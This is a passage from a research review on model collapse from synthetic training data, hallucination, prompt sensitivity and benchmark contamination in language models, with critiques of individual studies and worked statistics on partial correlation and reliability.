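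This growing overconfidence resembles the second stage in Gemma, where the model assigned high probabilities to false answers. Model collapse may lead to hallucination in this way, but a model can be overconfident about the next token without stating anything false, and the experiment did not include factual questions.

Longer training with more real text repaired more of the damage. Zhang took models from different generations of one run on the children's stories and trained them briefly on a mixture with 0.5% real text. Perplexity ended at 64 for the generation-2 model and 124 for the generation-8 model. With 10% real text and longer training, every model reached a perplexity between 37 and 41.

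*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that outsiders could apply to a deployed model without access to its internals. It converts the model's outputs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and tracks how widely those lists vary. This could reveal a loss of variety, but it would not detect false outputs that remained varied.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

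Early experiments on model collapse replaced all the training data with model-written text at each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, instead added the new text to all the earlier data. Error on real data grew with each generation when new text replaced old, but stayed bounded when text accumulated, even though human text made up a shrinking share of the total.

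Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom worked on that experiment, point out that nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and that developers' datasets have been growing and improving. But developers can't keep training on everything forever, so full accumulation is also unrealistic. *Collapse or Thrive* describes a compromise in which all the text accumulates but each generation trains on a sample of fixed size. Under this arrangement, error rose slowly rather than rapidly.

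These results concern average error on real data. Schaeffer and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has worked out how accumulation affects other forms of collapse, such as the loss of rare material and the appearance of false output. They expect some rare material to disappear even under realistic conditions, but they don't know how much.

They also calculate that, under simple repeated sampling, the number of generations before total collapse, when only one item remains, is proportional to the size of the dataset. With as much text as the web contains, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But many facts can disappear long before that, as in the earlier example of 1,000 facts.

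The objection about realism applies only partly to the Gemma experiment. In the runs with 25% and 50% synthetic data, at least half of every training set was real text, and the model still gave more false answers. However, those runs discarded the synthetic text from earlier generations, and each training set was tiny.

### Synthetic data that reduce hallucination

In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) found fewer hallucinations after training on questions written by models than on questions written by people. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer questions about a Samsung television from passages in its manual. Some versions trained on 534 questions from people, and others on 416 questions that Llama-3 or GPT-4o wrote about the same sections of the manual. Three annotators judged 100 answers from each version.

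Before any of this training, the annotators found hallucinations in 13 of Llama-3's answers. Training on human questions brought no improvement, with hallucinations in 13 or 14 answers, while the versions trained on synthetic questions had them in 7 or 9. The count fell to 6 when the researchers added 100 examples in which the right response was "I don't know".

A difference between 7 and 13 answers in 100 could easily be due to chance. Models wrote the answers in both kinds of training set, so the experiment compares only human-written and model-written questions. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the human questions may have led to more hallucination because they were more varied. If so, a narrow range of text was useful in a single round of training for a narrow task, although it is harmful when it narrows further over many generations.

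*It's All Training* (2026) describes a more ambitious use of synthetic data, in which models trained on nothing else. Language models wrote almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, mostly from passages in 58,698 Wikipedia articles. They wrote 100 questions for each passage, so even a fact that appeared only once in the articles could appear many times in the training text. Repeated self-training, by contrast, tends to lose rare facts.

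About 20% of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The paper reports that the resulting models had high factual precision, meaning that a large share of their claims were true. It attributes this partly to the models not inventing details about unfamiliar subjects. The models did worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, because their training covered only selected articles.

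The researchers also trained a 600-million-parameter model on the same questions and answers without the reasoning, which included symbols for how certain each step was. This model scored 9.1 points lower on TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, than the one trained with the reasoning, but it recalled facts about as well. This suggests that synthetic data can make a model more truthful without giving it more knowledge.

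### What decides the outcome

The effects differ by where the synthetic text gets its content and how often the process repeats:

| Study | Synthetic data | Factual errors | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keisha and colleagues | Many generations of continuations from a small assistant model | More | Worse, depending on prompt format |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Three rounds of text from larger base models | Slightly more | Not tested |
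| Zhang and Pavlick | One round of examples resembling real ones | Not tested | No consistent change |
| Zhang and Pavlick | One round of examples that always reward a shortcut | Not tested | Much worse |
| Lewis and colleagues | One round of questions and answers based on a manual | Possibly fewer | Not tested |

Synthetic data seem more likely to preserve or improve factual accuracy when their facts come from documents instead of a model's memory. The subject of the text also matters. When Keisha and colleagues replaced the general Wikipedia passages with passages related to world religions, accuracy on that subject fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation instead of 0.84, although the benefit did not extend to other subjects. The effect on robustness seems to depend mainly on whether the synthetic data exaggerate a pattern that the model can exploit.

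Only the Gemma experiment measured both false answers and prompt sensitivity, so there is little evidence that synthetic data cause both. Even if they do, the two effects may not be independent, because learning from an earlier model's false and contradictory statements could make a model more sensitive to prompts. Researchers could test this by correcting the false statements in the synthetic text without changing its style or variety. If prompt sensitivity still increased, the false statements could not be the only cause of the increase.

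## Comparisons question by question

Researchers can also look for links between failures without training a model, by checking whether the failures occur on the same questions. If missing knowledge makes a model both hallucinate and react to wording, its false answers should often be the ones that change when someone rewords the question. If contamination makes a model react to wording, rewording should lower its accuracy most on the questions it has memorised. Researchers can't test either prediction with average scores, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

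### Stable and unstable errors

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked 16 open models the same multiple-choice questions many times, with small changes to the prompt. They measured each model's ambiguity, which is the share of questions in a test on which its choice changed at least once. They also measured its self-consistency on each question, which is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same choice. If a model picks one option in 15 of 20 versions and another in the remaining five, its self-consistency on that question is about 0.6.

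The researchers counted a question as stable if its self-consistency was at least 0.8. If a model alternates between two answers, it must give one of them about nine times in ten to reach that threshold. Each question is then stable and right, stable and wrong, or unstable. The unstable group includes questions that the model gets right with the standard prompt, since a slightly different prompt could have produced a false answer.

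One question concerns a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama-3-8B and its assistant version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made the same error, so an ordinary test would treat them alike. But when the researchers shuffled the answer options, Llama-3-8B switched between drugs, while the assistant version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

That question comes from Med-HALT, a test of medical knowledge. With 20 orders of the options, ambiguity ranged from 31% to 70% across the 16 models and exceeded 50% in 10 of them. Average accuracy barely changed. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, its standard deviation was only 0.4 percentage points, although the model changed its choice on 60.5% of questions.

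The published figures also give a minimum for the share of questions that a model always got wrong with the same choice. If a model's choice on a question never changes, the model is either always right or always wrong on that question. The always-right share can't exceed the average accuracy, so the always-wrong share is at least 100% minus accuracy minus ambiguity. The table applies this to two models with similar accuracy on Med-HALT, and to the same models on TruthfulQA.

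| Model | Test | Average accuracy | Ambiguity | Same wrong choice every time (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Med-HALT | 34.8% | 60.5% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Med-HALT | 34.6% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | TruthfulQA | 33.0% | 21.8% | 45.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 17.1% | 43.5% |

Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, which makes sense for a test built around misconceptions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up a bus seat during the civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin did so nine months earlier. The Parks version is more common online, so this error fits the account in which frequent patterns override rarer facts. On Med-HALT, the same model's unstable answers often involved numbers. It chose one, two, three or four as the minimum number of lobes needed to form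 a permanent tooth, depending on the order of the options, which looks more like guessing.

If these interpretations are right, false answers have at least two sources, and only guessing makes a model sensitive to the prompt. This distinction resembles the earlier one between semantic illusions and confabulations, which depends on whether any rewording corrects the answer. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because a model can switch among several false answers without ever giving the right one.

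The contrast between the tests is less clear than it looks, partly because Ganesh and colleagues varied the prompts differently for each. For TruthfulQA, they shuffled only the six solved examples before each question. For Med-HALT, they shuffled the answer options, which also affects any model that favours a particular letter. Some Med-HALT questions also refer to images that the test doesn't supply, and none of the models could abstain. For a third test, Wiki-FACTOR, in which models choose the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, they used an automatic tool to reword the text. Ambiguity was between 37% and 48%, with errors of both kinds, but nobody checked that the rewording preserved the meaning.

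A model's answers can also be stable without knowledge. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, Bloom-7.1B scored 50.0%, no better than chance, and changed its verdict on only 0.6% of claims. It probably gave almost every claim the same verdict. On another true-or-false test it again scored 50%, but changed its verdict on every statement. Its prompt sensitivity was therefore almost zero on one test and at the maximum on the other, although it apparently had no useful knowledge for either.

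Ganesh and colleagues then examined four methods of detecting hallucinations from a model's confidence or its judgement of its own answer. Across the 16 models, average detection scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 combinations of method and test, but between right and wrong answers in only six, none of them on TruthfulQA. The researchers' conclusion that such methods detect consistency instead of correctness fits TruthfulQA, where a model can confidently repeat a misconception. It is too strong for Med-HALT and Wiki-FACTOR, where some methods did separate right answers from wrong ones.

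### Rewording questions with free-form answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded the questions themselves and let 13 models write their own answers. They used four tests: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic checks on 92–98% of them, depending on the test.

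The models answered without random sampling, so a change in the answer should come from the wording. Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Results on individual questions changed much more. For up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings. Up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results, such as a right answer to one wording and a wrong answer to another. The paper's detailed tables imply a rate of about 65% for the smallest Qwen 3 model on GSM8K, so 47% may be too low.

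GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA show how the changes cancel out. Its accuracy was 38.3% on the original wordings and 38.4% when each question was scored by its most common result across wordings. But under the second method, 11.3% of the questions it had originally got right were no longer correct and 7.2% of the others became correct, which is about 45 of the 1,040 questions in each direction. The model answered only 25.0% of the questions correctly in every wording.

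Faghih and colleagues think that if a model answers at least one wording of a question correctly, it has the relevant knowledge but can't always retrieve it, because it is unlikely to guess a free-form answer. This is convincing for an obscure name, but less so for a question with only a few plausible answers, especially since eight or nine wordings give the model eight or nine chances to guess. The researchers also used the idea to design a remedy in which models paraphrase questions for themselves.

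### Whether false answers are the unstable ones

The detailed results allow a direct test of whether hallucination and prompt sensitivity occur on the same questions. The table shows how often different wordings of a question produced conflicting results. The first figure in each pair is for questions the model got right in the original wording, and the second is for the rest.

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
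|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26% / 36% | 23% / 54% | 34% / 42% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26% / 36% | 30% / 48% | 44% / 23% |
| GPT-4o | 27% / 45% | 29% / 51% | 60% / 41% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% / 60% | 55% / 49% | 73% / 42% |

On GSM8K, wrong answers were less stable than right ones in every model tested. On SimpleQA, right answers were usually the less stable ones.

The difficulty of the test explains most of this reversal. Suppose a model has some probability of answering each question correctly when the wording is chosen at random. On an easy test, most of these probabilities are close to 1, so a wrong answer usually comes from a borderline question that the model would get right with another wording. On a hard test, most are close to 0, so a right answer usually comes from a borderline question that the model would get wrong with another wording. The rarer result therefore tends to be less stable.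 Every entry in the table fits this pattern except GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, whose right answers were both rarer and more stable. Instability therefore seems to go with questions near the limit of a model's ability, whether its answer to the original wording was right or wrong.

The SimpleQA measurements may understate how unstable false answers are. Faghih and colleagues sorted factual answers into right, wrong and not attempted, so a model that gives a different wrong date for every wording of a question counts as perfectly consistent. Any change in the meaning of a right answer is counted, because it makes the answer wrong or turns it into an abstention.

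In the two mathematics tests, the researchers also compared the numerical answers and found variation even in stronger models. The multiple-choice studies by Ganesh and colleagues avoid the problem too, because they compare the chosen options. For open factual questions, researchers could check whether two wrong answers give the same date, person or place, which would distinguish an error that a model repeats from a new guess each time.

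### Flaws in grading and rewording

Hua and colleagues argue that rigid grading exaggerates prompt sensitivity. In support, they tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, they first graded the open model Gemma-2 by comparing the probabilities it gave to the answer options. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, graded the meaning of Gemma-2's written answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

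Model rankings also became more stable. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between pairs of templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. But on MATH, a rule-based grader that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as those from a model grader, which suggests that fixed rules can work well if they recognise all the ways of writing a right answer.

This objection is strong against studies of average scores, but the same paper contains evidence that answers to individual questions still change. Human graders checked 12 answers, one per template, to each of 300 questions. For 73% of questions, all 12 answers were right or all 12 were wrong. For the other 27%, some answers were right and some were wrong, even with human grading. On GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, the share was 48%. Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge was almost constant,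 yet the graders found both right and wrong answers to 14% of the sampled questions.

The objection applies more strongly to the results of Ganesh and colleagues, because they also chose answers by comparing the probabilities of the options and never had the models write free-form answers. But they kept the answer format fixed for Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, and average accuracy barely changed, without the large swings seen with Gemma-2.

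Most of the objection does not apply to the study by Faghih and colleagues. Four models judged each factual answer, and the researchers accepted a label only if at least three agreed, including both OpenAI judges. In mathematics, they treated equivalent answers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same.

Small grading errors can still add up when a question has many wordings. If a model answers all nine wordings of a question correctly but the grader misjudges 2% of answers at random, the chance that at least one answer gets the wrong grade is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. Some of the measured conflict could come from such errors, though a few misjudged answers would rarely change the most common result.

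Faulty paraphrases accumulate in the same way. For GSM8K, human annotators disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the pairs they judged. If every disagreement were a faulty paraphrase, and the faulty paraphrases were spread evenly, almost half of the sets of eight would contain at least one. Average accuracy on GSM8K also fell by 3 to 6 points in all 13 models, both strong and weak, as one would expect if some of the reworded problems no longer had the original answer.

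The researchers tested this possibility by keeping only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, which raised agreement with the human annotators to about 98%. They recalculated how often the most common result differed from the original. This share fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. It fell only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3-8B, and rose from 17.7% to 18.8% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. Faulty paraphrases may therefore account for a third to a half of the strongest models' small instability on arithmetic, but they explain little of the larger instability in weaker models.

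### Authors of academic papers

Changing the prompt made almost no difference to hallucination rates in a study of academic authorship. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked for the authors. Their main error rate is the number of invented and missing authors divided by the number of different names in the true and generated lists combined. If a paper has four authors and the model gives two of them plus two invented names, four of the six different names are errors, so the rate is 67%.

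The researchers used citations as a rough measure of how often a paper appears in training data. Highly cited papers did tend to appear more often in two public collections of training text. The average error rate in all three models was above 98% for papers with at most two citations, and between 17% and 36% for papers with more than 4,096. The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for field, year, number of authors and title length.

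They then tested three versions of the prompt on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with a sample of 1,004 papers. The average error rate was 86.4% with the original prompt, 86.2% with one that made an emotional appeal for care and accuracy, and 86.8% with one that asked the model to act as an authoritative scholar. The share of generated names that were invented changed by at most one percentage point. Citation count predicted errors about equally well with each prompt.

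This suggests that the rarity of a fact affects the average hallucination rate much more than the tone of the request. It does not show that individual answers were stable, because with error rates this high, DeepSeek-R1 could replace one invented list of authors with another for every paper without changing the average much. Zhong and colleagues reported averages without comparing the three answers to each question, and they changed the surrounding instructions more than the question. The prompt also required a list of names and had no option to abstain.

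Changing the task had a much larger effect. The researchers gave GPT-4o four lists of authors for each paper and asked it to choose the right one. For papers with at most two citations, its accuracy was about 1% when it had to write the names and 79%, after a correction for guessing, when it chose from the lists. In a harder version, each wrong list usually replaced a single author with a real collaborator of the first author. Accuracy fell to 53%, still far better than chance.

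A multiple-choice question puts the right answer in front of the model, so it is not just a rewording. GPT-4o may also have associated the right group of people with the paper's topic without having stored anything about the paper itself. Even so, the comparison casts some doubt on the idea that false answers about rare facts come from a complete lack of information. A model may retain enough to pick out the right answer but too little to write it unaided.

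### Contamination and rewording

Deliberately training a model on test questions can raise its score on the original wording and leave its score on paraphrases unchanged. Outsiders usually don't know which questions were in a commercial model's training data, so some researchers treat a lower score after rewording as a sign that the model had seen the test.

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 600 school science questions. Each model answered the questions in their original wording and in a paraphrase by the other model. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the paraphrases, although some wrong answers became right. Memorisation could explain the drop, but so could ordinary sensitivity to prompt wording, and the study did not check which questions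 had leaked into the training data. Manual inspection also showed that some paraphrases added or omitted information.

Faghih and colleagues give a good reason not to interpret every change as contamination. Memorisation doesn't explain why a model fails on the original wording and succeeds on a paraphrase. When GSM8K questions were paraphrased, for example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 37% of those it had originally got wrong and failed on 7% of those it had got right. Although it had originally got far fewer questions wrong than right, the gains outnumbered the losses.

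Gains do not rule out contamination, since memorisation may affect some questions while ordinary instability affects others. A better sign of contamination would be more losses than gains. GPT-4.1 did not show this pattern on SimpleQA. On MATH-500, 10 of the 13 models did, with a largest net loss of 4.7 points, but that comparison used at most 152 questions, and faulty paraphrases would also produce more losses than gains.

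*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* makes a stronger case for contamination, based on three experiments with six models. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each of about 100 questions from six MMLU subjects. One version was a paraphrase, and the other was indirect, describing the important people or things instead of naming them. The paper reports average accuracy of 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Accuracy on the indirect versions was 7.0 points lower than on the originals overall, and 19.8 points lower in law and ethics.

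Indirect wording can make a question harder for a model that has never seen it. If a question refers to the capital of France instead of Paris, the model has to identify the city before it can use what it knows about Paris. In law, a small change to the facts of a case can change the right answer. The paper describes no human check of the rewritten questions. There were only about 16 questions per subject, and all six models answered the same ones, so three bad rewrites that turned every model's right answer into a wrong one would account for a drop of about 19 points.

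The average drop of 7 points is also unreliable. The paper's results by subject average 66.0% on the original wordings, not 61.5%, though both averages should cover the same answers. Using 66.0% would make the drop 11.5 points. Most of the scores by model are consistent with a test of 96 questions, but the original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 0.588 and 0.529, match 10 and 9 right answers out of 17. Those two scores may come from a single subject, in which case the reported drops for the two models mean little.

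Another reason to doubt DeepSeek-R1's original score of 29.2% is that it is hardly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although DeepSeek-R1 is a strong reasoning model. The researchers explain the low score with results from a second experiment, in which each model had to restore a missing word from a question or a missing wrong option. DeepSeek-R1 never restored either exactly, but for 76.6% of the questions, its output shared at least half of its words with the missing option, the highest rate of the six models. The researchers infer that it had memorised the ideas in the test but not the wording.

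A failure to extract DeepSeek-R1's final answers would explain all these results more simply. Reasoning models often write a long passage before they answer. A grader that treated the whole passage as the answer would almost never find an exact match, but could easily find half the words of a short option somewhere in it. If that happened, the apparent memory of ideas is the result of another grading flaw.

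The missing-word test also exaggerates memorisation in the other models. These models restored the missing word exactly in 50–62% of questions, and the researchers compared this with a chance rate of about 0.002%, which assumes a random pick from the whole vocabulary. But language models learn to predict words from context, so a model can fill the gap in "the heart pumps ___ around the body" with "blood" without having seen that question. A fair baseline would be the success rate on new questions of the same kind.

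The remaining experiment searched the web for 513 MMLU questions. The researchers counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the exact answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this standard, 13.8% were contaminated. The paper then gives estimated score gains of 3.0 to 5.4 points for different groups of subjects, but these come from a formula:

estimated gain = accuracy × contamination rate × 0.4

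The researchers did not compare accuracy on contaminated and clean questions, so the estimate would rise with the contamination rate even if contamination had no effect.

The researchers also did not test whether the contaminated questions were the ones most sensitive to wording. They deliberately left the questions from the other two experiments out of the rewording experiment, and matched results loosely by subject instead. They connected the drop in law partly to a high contamination rate in accounting. They connected the drop in ethics, which came from the subject Moral Scenarios, to high rates in philosophy and in a different ethics subject. Science, technology and mathematics was the most contaminated group, but high-school mathematics lost only 5.1 points after indirect rewording.

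If memorisation made the six models sensitive to wording, those with more signs of memorisation should have lost more accuracy on the indirect versions. The paper does not report this correlation. Calculated here from its published scores, it is −0.12, so models with more signs of memorisation tended to lose slightly less. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship, and the faulty baselines could distort the correlation in either direction, but these data do not support the claim that contamination caused the drops.

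Comparing all three failures on the same questions requires a model whose training data are known. Researchers could use the public models that Wei and colleagues trained on some of the PopQA questions, ask every question in several checked wordings, and record each answer and whether it was right. If contamination causes prompt sensitivity, rewording should turn right answers wrong more often than it turns wrong answers right on the questions used in training, but not on the others. If missing knowledge causes both hallucination and prompt sensitivity, false answers to the questions left out of training should often change with the wording.

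## Comparisons across models

If one underlying weakness makes some models both more prone to hallucinate and more sensitive to wording, the two failures should be correlated across models. They could also be correlated just because both depend on general capability, so researchers have to control for capability first.

### Allowing for capability

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Suppose researchers score a group of models on truthfulness, on stability under rewording and on general capability, with higher scores always better. Truthfulness and stability correlate at 0.6, but capability could account for most of that, because it correlates at 0.8 with truthfulness and 0.7 with stability. If capability were the only connection between truthfulness and stability, they would still correlate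 at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

A partial correlation measures what remains. Researchers use a straight line to predict each model's truthfulness from its capability, and record how far the model lands above or below the prediction. They do the same for stability, then correlate the two sets of differences. The result follows directly from the three original correlations:

partial correlation = (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) ÷ √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.04 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 0.09

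In this example, models that are unusually truthful for their capability are barely more stable than other models.

A small partial correlation does not rule out a common cause, because the cause may also affect capability. For instance, a larger model can store more facts and usually scores higher on general tests. Controlling for capability would then remove most of the effect of size, even if size affected both failures.

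Factor analysis applies similar reasoning to many tests at once. It looks for a few unmeasured quantities, called factors, that could account for all the correlations between the tests. A test's loading is its correlation with a factor. If one factor accounts for all the correlations, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.83 for truthfulness, 0.72 for stability and 0.97 for capability reproduce the correlations in the example. But three loadings can fit most sets of three positive correlations, so this fit is not evidence for a single factor. Researchers need at least four tests before the data can contradict a single-factor explanation.

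If a study used several capability tests and several measures of failure, a common cause might appear as a second factor, separate from capability, that correlates with the failure measures. That factor would only describe how the failures vary together until someone identified what produces it and changed that.

### Related models and noisy scores

Fifty models rarely provide fifty independent pieces of evidence, because developers release a model in several sizes and versions that share much of their training text and design. If one developer's methods happen to produce models that are both truthful and stable, twenty versions from that developer are little more evidence than one that the two traits are linked.

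With 50 independent models, the 95% confidence interval around a partial correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.19 to 0.37. If the 50 models carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.71. Comparing models within a family, such as a small and a large version, partly avoids this problem.

Noise in the scores hides real correlations. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between models, and it limits the correlation that researchers can observe:

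observed correlation = real correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If half the variation in each of two failure scores is noise, a real correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3.

Noise in the capability score has the opposite effect, because controlling for a noisy score removes only part of capability's influence. Suppose the correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 in the example were for perfectly measured capability, but 20% of the variation in the actual capability scores was noise. The observed correlations would fall to 0.72 and 0.63, and the partial correlation between truthfulness and stability would rise from 0.09 to 0.28, even though the models were the same.

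Contamination can also distort the capability score. If leaked questions inflate a model's score, researchers will compare it with models that are stronger than it is. It will tend to hallucinate more than those models, even if contamination has no effect on hallucination. Small samples also make correlations imprecise. The correlation of −0.12 between signs of memorisation and loss of accuracy in six models, for example, is consistent with a real value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.77.

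### Knowledge and guessing

A model's knowledge and its willingness to guess can vary separately. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that tests AI models, measures both with factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" covers only the other questions:

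hallucination rate = false answers ÷ (false answers + partial answers + abstentions)

A rate of 100% means the model gave a false answer to every question it failed to get right, while 0% means it gave no false answers.

In the results after an October 2026 update, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra's high rate does not come from a lack of knowledge.

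The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of false ones, so some unpublished figures can be calculated from it. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the October results, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions falsely. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly that it answered falsely, was therefore 22 ÷ 32, or about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% falsely. Carbon answered somewhat fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but gave fewer than a quarter as many false answers.

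A weak model can also have a low hallucination rate. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. It abstained or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it did not get right.

How hallucination is measured affects any comparison with the other failures. The share of all questions that a model answers falsely tends to fall as accuracy rises, because each right answer leaves one fewer question to get wrong. That share will correlate with prompt sensitivity if stronger models are also less sensitive to prompt changes. The hallucination rate avoids this arithmetic link, but a model can lower it just by abstaining often.

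How often a model guesses can change sharply between versions. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess because training and benchmarks reward it, although the fall alone doesn't show what Google changed.

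Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index would be a poor control for capability here, because AA-Omniscience is one of its nine tests. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributed that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Adjusting for the index would therefore remove some of the difference in hallucination that researchers want to explain.

AA-Omniscience can also be used to check for contamination, since some of its questions are public and others are private. If models had learned the public answers, they should score higher on the public questions. Across 86 models, the average public score was 0.2 points lower than the average private score, and the two scores correlated at 0.991. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain the large differences in guessing. But with so little sign of contamination, the benchmark can't show whether contaminated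 models hallucinate more.

### Unsupported claims in data research

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, tested whether models that investigate data more successfully also make fewer unsupported claims. They gave each model a database and the name of something to investigate, such as a patient or a company, but no question. The model wrote database queries and Python code, decided when to stop, and reported its findings. The researchers scored these findings against 2,058 facts taken from material withheld from the models, including doctors' notes and the text of annual reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average accuracy, 47.7%.

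The researchers also examined 1,850 findings from ten models for hallucinations, which they defined, unusually, as true findings that the model could not have inferred from the data it had seen. For example, some models explained a change in a company's accounts by naming a real acquisition that the data didn't mention. In the hospital database, some queries returned only part of a patient's medication list, and models filled in other drugs that doctors often prescribe for the same condition.

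These claims are unsupported, so they count as hallucinations in the broad sense, but they may also be signs of contamination. The researchers looked for such claims because a model that had memorised facts about a company could appear to have discovered those facts in the data. The measure excludes ordinary false statements, so a low rate here doesn't imply a low rate on AA-Omniscience.

The average rate ranged from 0.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.7% for Qwen3-Next. Liu, Yu and colleagues report that its correlation with accuracy was extremely weak and not statistically significant. The correlation calculated from their published averages for the ten models is 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.53 to 0.71. The data are consistent with no relation or with a fairly strong one in either direction.

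Noise may also have hidden a relation. The sample had only about 60 findings for each model in each of the three databases, so one extra hallucination could raise a rate by more than a percentage point. MiniMax-M2's rate was 0% in one database and 9.1% in another.

### Prompt sensitivity in 50 open models

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that affect prompt sensitivity across many models. They measured how changing the prompt alters the effects of word combinations, as well as whether it changes the final answer.

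An interaction is the effect that a group of words has only when all of them are present. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean that he is a beginner, which neither word means alone. To measure such an effect, the researchers hide different words and record a score for the right answer, the logarithm of its odds. Suppose the score is 2.0 with both words visible, 0.7 with only "green", 0.6 with only "hand" and 0.5 with neither. The interaction is then:

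2.0 − 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.2

The interactions for every possible group of words add up exactly to the model's original score. Most interactions are negligible, and the largest 3–5% reproduce the score closely.

The researchers then made small changes to the format around a multiple-choice question, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", and measured the important interactions again. If an interaction has strength a in one format and b in the other, its relative change is:

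|a − b| ÷ ((|a| + |b|) ÷ 2)

This is 0 if nothing changes, about 0.67 if the strength doubles and 2 if it reverses direction. A model's sensitivity score is the average of this value over interactions, questions and pairs of formats.

The model switched from the right answer to a wrong one on a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

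Across the 50 models, sensitivity ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. When a model's answer changed, about half of its important interactions had reversed direction. Most of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Models with higher sensitivity scores also gave less consistent answers, so the measure tracks ordinary prompt sensitivity. It is less clear that instability matters when the answer doesn't change, because the user sees no failure.

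Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- Almost all assistant versions were less sensitive than the base models they came from.
- Within a series, sensitivity fell as the number of parameters rose.
- Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of them. The difference remained when the researchers compared models that used similar numbers of parameters at a time.
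- Solved examples in the prompt lowered sensitivity, and for most models the first example had the largest effect.

Half of the 50 models belonged to the Qwen family, so the overall ranking provides much less independent evidence than 50 unrelated models would. The comparisons within families are more convincing. The same factors also mattered when the researchers used open-ended tasks, paraphrased the prompts or reordered the instructions.

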